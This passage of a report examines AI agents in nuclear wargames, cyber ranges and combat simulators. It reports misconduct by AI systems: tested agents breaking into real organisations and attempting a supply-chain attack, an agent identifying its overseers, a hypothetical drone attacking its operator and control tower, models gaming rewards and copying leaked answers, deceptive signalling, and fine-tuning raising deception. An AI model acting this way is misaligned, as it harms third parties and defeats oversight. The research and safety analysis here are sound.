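| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 1.2 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% | 20.4 |

Unlike the other models, GPT-4-Base had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. It gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its justification for one nuclear attack.

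A player who picked at random from 27 actions would choose each one 3.7 per cent of the time, so a nuclear rate of 7 per cent may partly reflect a model that follows instructions poorly and picks moves somewhat at random. GPT-3.5's results are probably more informative, because that model had been through RLHF and still launched nuclear strikes in a scenario that began at peace.

Nuclear actions made up 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions, an average of 1.2 per game, because each game contained several hundred actions. If they fell at random across the games, about 70 per cent of games would contain at least one. The true share could be lower because strikes may cluster, with one provoking another. Payne's results can't be compared directly with the 0.21 per cent because he counts the share of games with nuclear use, which is much larger than the share of actions.

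### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play against each other as leaders of two nuclear superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then chose a signal, which is what it claimed it would do, and an action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions came from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers Payne used to rank them.

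After each turn, the side that had picked the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two options. A side won outright if it got 5 points ahead. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that raised the action by one to three steps.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. In 76 per cent of games, at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear attack.

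The models differed in how far they went and in when they won:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The table therefore includes accidental escalation as well as the models' deliberate choices. Some of the tactical nuclear use could also have been accidental, since 86 per cent of games had at least one accident.

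Deadlines seem to have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour a great deal. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one, counting both sides of its game against itself. Payne suggests that RLHF made it reluctant to escalate but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this, though he acknowledges that he can't prove it from outside OpenAI. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may have contributed. Whatever the cause, a model that seems restrained in one test can behave very differently in another.

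The other side de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

The rules of Payne's wargame offer a simple explanation for this result, which he describes as puzzling and somewhat alarming. A player who makes a concession while the opponent attacks has picked the lower option and so loses territory. The models could have noticed this, because they could see the outcomes of earlier turns. Higher levels of combat also damaged both sides' forces, but territory decided who won, so a player who wanted to win had little reason to make concessions.

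Payne's evidence of deception is also weaker than it first appears. Claude did what it had signalled 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went further than its signal 70 per cent of the time. Payne sees this as building trust in order to exploit it. But in one part of his appendix, he writes that a player sees the opponent's signal only on the following turn, together with the action. If so, a false signal is exposed as soon as it arrives and can mislead the opponent only about later turns. Elsewhere in the appendix, he describes signals as a way to communicate within a turn, so it isn't clear which rule applied.

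### Whether the model or the game causes escalation

One explanation for why language models escalate is the text they learn from. In a 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue that this text is "heavily skewed toward coercive strategies" and contains much less about how to de-escalate. Rivera and colleagues had suggested in 2024, without testing the idea, that models may escalate because scholars of international relations write more about how nations escalate than about how they de-escalate.

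In September 2026, League and Dawson proposed another explanation in the same outlet, that escalation depends on the objectives a game sets. They had models play Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims and carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

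The results suggest that the objective matters, because restraint persisted when the weapons changed but not when the goal did. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, which they acknowledge is too few to settle the question. If they ran a version five times and saw no nuclear use, that would still be compatible with a true rate as high as 45 per cent.

Their games also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their players wrote moves freely, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. Their players also had no set goals in the first two versions, whereas Payne made one side the aggressor. His scenarios could also add pressure. In one game, Claude cited its role as aggressor and the instruction that "this opportunity may not come again" as reasons to press its advantage, which fits League and Dawson's explanation quite well.

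The objective can't explain everything, though. In Payne's alliance scenario, the game between Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats, while GPT-5.2's game against itself never went beyond signalling. Both games offered the same menu of actions, so the difference came from the models or from chance. With only one game per pairing, chance is hard to rule out.

Snow Globe hints that a game's format also affects how models play. GPT-3.5 was among the most escalatory models in Rivera and colleagues' games, where it chose actions from a menu. In Snow Globe's open-ended games, it showed some of Mistral 7B's tendency to negotiate even when its character called for something else. The scenarios and instructions also differed, so this is only a reason to test different formats with those held constant.

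The two explanations are compatible. Red was told to settle the dispute on its own terms, but it was not told to use nuclear weapons. The objective may explain why Red tried to win, and the training text may explain why it chose nuclear weapons as the means. The restraint in the first two versions should reassure armed forces only a little, because the enemy in a wargame usually does have an objective.

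### An experiment that could separate the causes

A better experiment would vary Red's objective, the move format and the model separately. Red would either get no objective or be told to settle the dispute on its own terms. Players would either write their moves freely or choose from a menu. Six models from different developers would each play all four combinations, for a total of 24 conditions.

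The scenario, forces, number of turns and umpire would stay the same, and the rules wouldn't award territory just for picking the more extreme move. People who don't know which model or objective produced a free-text move would place it on the same escalation ladder as the menu options.

With 100 games in each condition, a measured rate of nuclear use near 50 per cent would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points. This would take 2,400 games in total, which seems feasible because League and Dawson say that AI players can complete hundreds of games in hours.

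Suppose one model's rates of nuclear use came out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Free text | Menu |
|---|---|---|
| No objective | 10% | 40% |
| Settle the dispute on its own terms | 60% | 90% |

Here the objective adds 50 points in either format, and the menu adds 30 points with or without the objective, so neither effect would depend on the other. If all six models showed this pattern, the game's design would explain most of the escalation. If some models stayed near zero in all four conditions and others stayed high, differences between the models would explain more of it.

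Running more games with the same model would give a more precise estimate of its rate but wouldn't show whether the model is biased. League and Dawson argue that detecting bias requires a comparison with something outside the model. The obvious choice would be human players with the same instructions, because people might also use nuclear weapons if told to win. There is some evidence that models differ from people. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

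Even this experiment wouldn't show whether the training text is the cause, because models from different developers differ in many other ways. To test that, researchers would have to vary the text itself. They could take one model with public weights and train three copies a little further: one on accounts of crises that ended in compromise, one on writing about deterrence and coercion, and one on unrelated text for comparison. All three would then play the same games.

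If Panda and Reddie are right, the first copy should use nuclear weapons less often than the third, and the second should use them more often. If there were no difference, their explanation would look weaker but could still be true, because a little extra training may not undo what a model learned from a far larger body of text.

This kind of research is only beginning. On 29 and 30 September 2026, the U.S. Naval War College hosted the first conference on AI in analytical wargaming, which uses repeated games to test specific hypotheses.

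## Cyber ranges and the agents trained in them

A cyber range is an isolated computer network built for practising attack and defence. Its computers run real software, so the result of an attack can be observed directly, whereas in a wargame an umpire or a simulator has to decide it.

Cyber ranges are a special case among training environments because they can run the same operating systems, servers and security products as a company or an army. AlphaDogfight's simulator, by contrast, only approximated an F-16, and engineers had to correct their agents after flights in the real aircraft. An agent that learns to break into a server in a range may need little adaptation to break into the same kind of server elsewhere. Ranges still differ from working networks, mainly because they usually have no employees using the computers and often have nobody watching for intruders.

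### Simulated networks and real ones

The argument applies only to ranges made of real computers or virtual machines (programs that behave like separate computers). Many environments for cyber agents contain no working software.

CybORG, built by Australia's defence science agency, has two forms. *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), a review of the field, describes its simulation as a finite state machine, which is a list of the states the network can be in and the actions that move it between them. To attack a server, an agent picks "exploit", and the simulator checks whether the preconditions hold. The agent never writes commands, so it doesn't learn to write them. The other form, which isn't public, builds the network from machines in Amazon's cloud. According to *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023), the developers wanted to train agents quickly in simulation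 and then test them on real systems.

Skills learned in abstract simulations don't carry over easily, even to other simulations. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained an attacker in the simulator CyberWheel and moved it to another, NetSecGame, without retraining. The attacker won 99.1 per cent of its games in CyberWheel but 47.4 per cent in NetSecGame, even though they had translated both simulators' observations and actions into common terms.

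They then added an encoder, a neural network that makes data from the two simulators look alike. This cut the gap from 51.7 percentage points to 15.3, but only because the attacker won less often in CyberWheel, its original simulator. It now won 60.5 per cent of games there and 45.2 per cent in NetSecGame. The encoder helped much more in a third simulator, where the attacker won all 20 games with it and none without it. Saika and colleagues also report that transferred agents made choices much like those of native agents on virtual machines. This comparison did not measure how often the agents succeeded, and the researchers leave full results on virtual machines to future work.

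### The Cyber Grand Challenge, CybORG and CAGE

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge ended in Las Vegas in August 2016 with a contest between seven programs. Without human help, each had to find flaws in unfamiliar software, repair its own copy and prove that its rivals' copies were still vulnerable. The score also depended on keeping the software running. Mayhem, from ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. The software ran on a simplified operating system written for the contest, so the programs would have needed more work to handle software on ordinary computers.

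Reinforcement learning came to the field later. *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, links the arrival of cyber training environments to OpenAI's Gym, the interface described earlier. One such environment, CybORG, became the basis of the CAGE challenges, in which entrants train a defender against scripted attackers. The first two challenges involved a defender of a small company network, and the third involved several defenders of a network of drones, according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023). The UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, funded *CybORG++* (2024), which includes a debugged version of the second challenge's environment.

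*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a winning entry. The defender was tested separately against two active attackers and one that did nothing, in games of 30, 50 and 100 steps, with 1,000 games for each combination. It could only lose points, so a perfect score was 0, and it lost 10 points for every step in which the attacker held the operational server. Its worst average score was −8.09, in the 100-step games against one of the active attackers.

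Such scores show that any compromise of the server must have been brief or rare, which is a good result in a 100-step game. They don't quite support the paper's conclusion that, on average, the server was never compromised. If an attacker held the server for a single step in 80 per cent of games, the defender would lose only 8 points a game on average.

In CAGE Challenge 4, a team of defenders protects a larger network. The team loses points when simulated users can't do their work or reach services, and when the attacker succeeds in doing damage. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders that other researchers most often compare theirs with. They reproduced the published scores, −193.68 for KEEP and −129.53 for H-MARL Expert, but found that these scores measure defence less well than they seem to.

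Part of the problem is that every order to restore a computer from a clean copy loses the defender one point, even if the simulator discards the order because the defender is still busy. The challenge's published reward tables don't mention this penalty. It makes up 41 per cent of KEEP's losses. It also accounts for 40.3 of the 50.9 points by which H-MARL Expert led in one of the audit's comparisons, so most of that lead came from ordering fewer restorations. H-MARL Expert may still be the better defender, but its lead in protecting the network is much smaller than its lead in points.

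Chance also affects the scores. The top two entries on the official leaderboard were 4.65 points apart, while the audit's 95 per cent interval for each defender's score was about 20 points wide.

Both defenders also did far worse against an attacker written by Rice and colleagues, which used the same actions as the official attacker but gained control faster and spent more of its time doing damage. KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843. These drops show the weakness of training against one scripted opponent. Rice and colleagues know of no organisation that protects a working network with a defender trained by reinforcement learning, which is unsurprising given these results.

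### CASTLE and the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA (2022) announced the Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments (CASTLE) programme in October 2022. The programme aims to make the training networks more realistic. MeriTalk's *DARPA seeks to harness AI for automated cyber assessments* lists three tasks for researchers: building realistic networks automatically, training agents to keep a network working under attack, and mapping the paths an attacker could take.

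CASTLE is a research programme rather than a contest, so it has no leaderboard. DARPA's *CASTLE* page promises public datasets for comparing defences but gives no results. Other sources describe some of the work. Vanderbilt University built a testbed of emulated machines for the second CAGE challenge. SoS-VO's *Research Team Status*, a progress report from a project that used the testbed, says the project's demonstration highlighted differences between CybORG and the testbed. One grant, described on the University of Virginia's *RAMPART* page, runs until August 2027, so it's too early to judge the programme.

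The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, produced much clearer results. Seven teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in real open-source software without human help. The organisers had added extra flaws to the software. Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second, says the scoring rewarded finding a flaw, proving that it existed and patching it correctly, as well as speed and accuracy.

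The results improved a lot in the year between the semifinal, reported by DARPA (2024), and the final, reported in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025):

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Inserted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Other, real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

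DARPA first counted 70 inserted flaws in the final and later corrected this to 63. Its announcement also calls the 68 per cent a share of the flaws that teams found, but 43 is 68 per cent of all 63 inserted flaws and 80 per cent of the 54 that teams found.

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. The 18 real flaws are the most interesting result because nobody had planted them for the contest. The systems found them in software that people use, so the result did not have to transfer from simulation to reality. This supports the argument about real software better than anything in CAGE does.

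### Why a defensive prize also rewards attackers' skills

Suppose a hospital's records program reserves space for a name of 64 letters but never checks the name's length. A longer name can overwrite other data in the computer's memory. An agent can find the flaw by reading the code or trying unusual inputs, and prove it exists with an input that crashes the program. A defender would then add a length check, while an attacker would try to use the flaw to take control of the computer.

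Finding a software flaw and proving it exists are useful to both attackers and defenders, and the AI Cyber Challenge gave points for both steps. It would be hard to design a prize that didn't reward them, because a system can't repair a flaw it hasn't found, and without proof the volunteers who maintain open-source software would have to check many false alarms. Andrew Carney, who managed the challenge, also said there was evidence that finding a flaw helps a system write the patch.

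Defenders reply that these tools help them fix flaws faster. DARPA required the finalists to release their systems, and four of the seven were public on the day of the announcement. Teams submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes and spent about $152 per task, while companies pay outside researchers hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a flaw. The comparison slightly understates the systems' cost, because $152 is the cost of attempting a task and not every attempt found a flaw, but they would still be cheap at several times the price.

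Some evidence also comes from outside the contest. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using language models to look for mistakes in the setup of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. Anthropic gave technology vendors access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in their products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

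This is good evidence that AI can speed up repairs, but weaker evidence that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. In the final, teams found 11 inserted flaws that nobody patched, and provided 11 patches for the 18 real ones. A published patch also protects only the computers where someone installs it.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* says the NCSC received more reports of them in November than in the previous six months combined, though some of the increase may come from victims paying more attention to AI. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the attackers exploited old weaknesses, and AI made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. Fixing those weaknesses sooner would probably have helped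 these victims more than finding new ones sooner.

### The AI Security Institute's ranges

The clearest measurements of how well current agents attack networks come from AISI, a UK government organisation founded in 2023. Its ranges belong to an AI safety testing programme rather than the defence-funded line of work.

AISI uses its ranges to test language models that other organisations have trained, but a developer could also train an agent in a similar range. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, contains a 32-step attack, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes as falling into nine milestones. A developer could shape the agent's reward by giving it points for each milestone.

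The Last Ones is a simulated company network of virtual machines. An AI model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

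In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, about a quarter of the time two equally good models would differ by at least as much as the newer and older versions did. But the newer version was probably better, because it also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that range before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

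Both ranges were easy targets in some respects, since they had no defenders and didn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then built harder ranges. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results from a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took about 15 hours.

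Several conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such tasks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network had automatic protection on its computers but no people or AI responding to the attack, and that one Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the range. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into. NCSC's Peter Haigh said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

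Even so, a real network might not be harder to attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports Haigh's comment that Zero Energy may be more secure than many working networks. Real companies have old computers and forgotten accounts, which Zero Energy lacked.

AI models have also improved quickly in tests on real products, so their rapid improvement in AISI's ranges isn't just a result of how AISI builds them. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult group.

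### When agents under test reached real systems

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into the systems of real organisations. Agents also took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations while AISI was comparing an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI later examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or services that the target relies on.

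This can't happen in CybORG's simulation, where "exploit" only changes an entry in the program's record of the network. In a range, the agent runs real tools, which work just as well on any outside computer the range is connected to. This realism makes the agent's skills useful elsewhere, but it also makes a mistake in the setup dangerous.

The network therefore has to keep the agent inside the range, because telling it to stay there is not enough. The safest option is to have no internet connection, as in the Zero Energy tests, though the range then needs its own copies of any software or documentation the agent would normally download. If a test needs a connection, it should reach only a short list of approved addresses, and someone should be watching the traffic and able to stop the run.

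Engineers also need to test the isolation, because setup errors are easy to miss. The error in Zero Energy gave the models extra access only within the range, but a similar error at its outer boundary could have let them out. AISI's search of its own platform suggests that language models could help find such errors before a test begins. Outside information can also leak in. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its test environments had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, despite measures meant to prevent this.

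Some plans would make isolation harder. HSToday's notice of the CASTLE programme describes running agents inside monitored sections of live networks. Training there would be much closer to real conditions, but a mistake in isolating the section would give the agent direct access to a network that people depend on.

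## Faults and habits an agent can learn from its simulator

In many simulators, an agent can learn tactics that work only because of a mistake in the software. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns points, including behaviour that exploits a bug. Cyber ranges pose the opposite risk, because what an agent learns there also works on real networks.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprises from machine learning research, separates flawed scores from environments that allow too much. The distinction is useful because a flawed score needs a new reward, while an environment that allows too much needs a bug fix or a new rule. Two other common sources of trouble in combat simulators are predictable opponents and information that no real sensor would provide.

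### Scores that pay for the wrong thing

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit. Its designers rewarded the agents for damaging an enemy's health or shields, but the shields of the Protoss, one of the game's races, regenerate. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to spare a damaged enemy until its shields recovered and then shoot it again.

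The agents earn points for damaging a shield and lose none when it recovers, so they gain from a cycle that ends where it began. This breaks Ng and colleagues' rule for safe reward shaping. If a shield falls from 50 points to 0 and then recovers, the enemy is as strong as before, but the agents have earned 50 points. If the designers had deducted those points as the shield recovered, the cycle would have earned nothing.

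The boat-racing game CoastRunners had a similar fault. It gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the targets reappeared. An agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, yet the agent scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average. On a course where targets didn't reappear, the same reward might have worked well, so designers have to check a reward together with the map. AGAMOTTO's squads, which scored well without killing anyone, may have had the same kind of problem.

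### Physics and rules that agents can exploit

The US Army researchers who trained commanders for the TigerClaw battle found that an agent in early experiments had exploited a flaw in the simulator that let armoured vehicles cross impassable terrain (*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*). TigerClaw's main obstacle was a riverbed with only a few crossing points, so an agent that could send vehicles over such ground would avoid the battle's main problem. The researchers warn that people often miss these exploits until they look closely at what the trained agent does.

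Fixing one fault can also expose another. After the StarCraft designers closed the shield loophole, their agents broke the simulator itself, according to Dharna and colleagues.

The best-known case is much older. Douglas Lenat of Stanford University wrote Eurisko, a program that combined and modified concepts to find new rules of thumb. In 1981 he entered it in the US championship of Traveller, a science-fiction wargame in which each player designs a fleet on a budget of one trillion credits. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how it prepared. Lenat gave it 146 concepts from the game, each with a number rating its worth. Eurisko designed fleets, fought simulated battles with them and adjusted the numbers. For example, it cut the worth of energy guns from 500 to 100 after finding that ships could easily carry enough armour to stop them.

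After about 10,000 battles, Eurisko had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most players brought about 20 agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. In the first match, the opponent destroyed 50 of Eurisko's ships but lost 19 of its own 20. Eurisko also had a tiny unarmed ship that was almost impossible to hit, an idea that came from a practice battle in which a lifeboat had survived round after round. It designed another ship solely to destroy lifeboats, in case an opponent had the same idea.

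The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and published the final version only about a week before the tournament. Eurisko won again because some of its rules of thumb still applied. Lenat did not enter again because the organisers had told him they would end the tournament if he won a third time.

All these designs were legal, so it's debatable whether Eurisko exploited a fault or just played well. Traveller's ships are imaginary, so nobody can check whether 96 slow ones would really beat 20 agile ones. In a navy's simulator, the same result could be a valuable discovery or a sign that the rules set the price of armour too low, and only evidence about real ships could show which. The ship that nobody could hit looks more like a gap in the rules.

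Lenat also deserves more of the credit than he usually gets. He read the results each morning, removed mistakes and encouraged promising ideas, and he credited the win 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to Eurisko. In one strange mistake, a rule that did nothing useful kept rising in worth because it identified the most valuable new concepts and entered its own name as their creator.

Eurisko had some military funding, though the known grant wasn't for the tournament. The Office of Naval Research, the US Navy's research funder, paid for theoretical parts of the work on designing microchips with Eurisko. Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where Lenat (1982) lists himself as a consultant, supplied computers. Lenat's later paper on the program, *EURISKO*, lists the "design of naval fleets" among the program's eight fields, but this seems to mean Traveller's fleets, not the Navy's.

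The US Air Force now asks about loopholes before it adopts a game. AFWERX's *Wargaming and AI for All* (2023) is a briefing for companies whose games might provide data for training agents. On a page headed "Past Failures to Avoid", AFWERX asks what loopholes people or reinforcement learning agents have found in the game's mechanics, and how many users the game has worldwide. The briefing also advises against building new games for agents. A popular game has the advantage that many players have already searched it for loopholes.

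### Opponents that repeat themselves

Strand and colleagues note that the hand-written opponents in fighter pilots' simulators are often so predictable that instructors have to spend time controlling them manually. Nobody can do that for the 212,000 battles that the Army's commander fought in OpSim.

In the StarCraft version of TigerClaw, the Red force either followed the same scripted plan in every battle or was controlled by the game's built-in opponent, which made an all-out attack. Training against only these two enemies doesn't teach an agent how to respond to a feint or a reserve. Agents can do much worse against unfamiliar opponents. The losses of the cyber defender KEEP, for example, grew about sixfold against an unfamiliar attacker.

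Opponents that learn can also increase their own reward in ways that make training fail. In PAIRED, a training method that Dharna and colleagues describe, one program sets tasks for two agents and gets a higher reward when the first outscores the second. In a robotics experiment, that program seemed to learn to distinguish between the agents. It pushed harder against the second agent's robot and made things easier for the first. This widened the gap in scores, as the reward required, but the training failed. An armed force that used a program to invent scenarios for its agents could have the same problem.

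### Information no sensor would give

AlphaDogfight's agents always knew their opponent's exact position, so they had no reason to learn to search for an enemy or to guess where one had gone. The opponent can also have too much information. At the highest of its ten levels, StarCraft II's built-in opponent uses information that players don't have. An agent training against it could learn that hiding is useless, although hiding might work well against people.

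OpSim avoids part of this problem by showing an agent only what its units' own sensors would pick up. That makes learning harder, but the agent practises with gaps in its knowledge like those a commander would have.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

In 2023, many news outlets reported that a simulated US Air Force drone had attacked its operator. Gizmodo reports that the story came from a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that May.

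According to the society's original summary, preserved in Willison (2023), the drone's task was to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human had the final say on each attack. Training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was the preferred outcome, and it attacked the operator because the operator's refusals prevented this. Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator* quotes a further part of the story, in which the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

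None of this happened, even in a simulator. Hamilton told the society that he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment. The society's correction, reproduced in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*, quotes him as saying "We've never run that experiment". It also says that the idea came from outside the military and that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, in simulation or in reality.

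The reasoning about rewards is still sound, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each site it destroys, and the operator forbids attacks on 3 of 10 sites. A drone that obeys earns 70 points. If the simulator treats silence as permission, a drone that first kills the operator earns 100. A penalty for killing the operator removes this incentive only if it exceeds 30 points, but the drone can still earn 100 by destroying the tower, which carries no penalty.

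Penalizing the drone for attacking the tower would leave other loopholes open. A better solution is to treat silence as a refusal and give no points for attacks without permission. The drone then needs both the operator and the tower to earn any points. However, it would now benefit from anything that makes the operator approve more attacks, such as a misleading report.

The thought experiment is a good argument for checking rewards, but it provides no evidence about any drone and can't show how likely any of this is. An agent could learn to attack its operator only in a simulator where it could destroy the operator or the tower, and only if it happened to try this during training. AlphaDogfight's simulator contained two aircraft and no operator.

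### Whether bad habits spread to other tasks

The faults described so far affect how an agent fights. If the agent is a general language model that also writes reports or software, training in conflict might also change how it behaves in that other work.

There is some evidence that the effects of narrow training can spread like this. In an experiment first reported in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the existing model a little further) on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

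Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested the effect more widely. They fine-tuned eight models with public weights on each of 13 datasets, including incorrect financial advice and insecure code. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same questions with harmless answers. They tested every model for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, using 3,202 items in all and leaving out any on the subject of the training.

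If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it, their measure is:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A model that goes from 20 to 60 per cent has a Δ of 0.5, because its rate has risen by half of the largest possible increase. These were the averages over all 13 datasets:

| Model | Average Δ | Δ for deception | Change in ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
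| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

The control models barely changed, so the harmful answers caused the effect, not fine-tuning in general. Some of Ministral's high score may come from lost ability, since a less capable model also gives more false answers. The increase in deception is smaller than it looks, because the models already gave deceptive answers to 46 to 70 per cent of the test items before fine-tuning. For Gemma-4-31B, a Δ of 0.425 therefore means a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points.

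Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method may have had less effect on this model than on the others because it leaves an important part of 48 of the model's 64 layers untouched. The two newest models had the lowest scores, but this may not mean that newer models resist the effect. The researchers also trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so the exact ranking could change with another run.

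The insecure code affected these models much less than the GPT-4o result might suggest. Models fine-tuned on it gave misaligned answers at an average rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that researchers usually ask in this field, though discrimination increased on the wider test. Other data can strongly affect a single model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

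The role that training data implies for a model may matter more than the skill it teaches. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared when researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The paper's own experiments point to a "persona", a pattern of activity that the model already has before fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 per cent.

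These results are somewhat reassuring for wargames. A model that attacks an enemy in an openly labelled exercise is doing its assigned job, which resembles the security course more than the hidden flaws. A game that rewards needless killing or lying to allies may be closer to the harmful data. None of these experiments used a military simulator, so nobody yet knows which comparison is better.

### Models that learned to cheat

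Language models also exploit faults in their training tasks. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that had to repair or write software and found that the answers were still on the computer. One looked up the correct fix in the project's stored history, and another copied the finished code from a leftover folder. The models had information that a programmer facing a new problem wouldn't have, just as an agent in a simulator can have information it wouldn't have in the real world. The developers removed the old files and protected the tests that decide the score.

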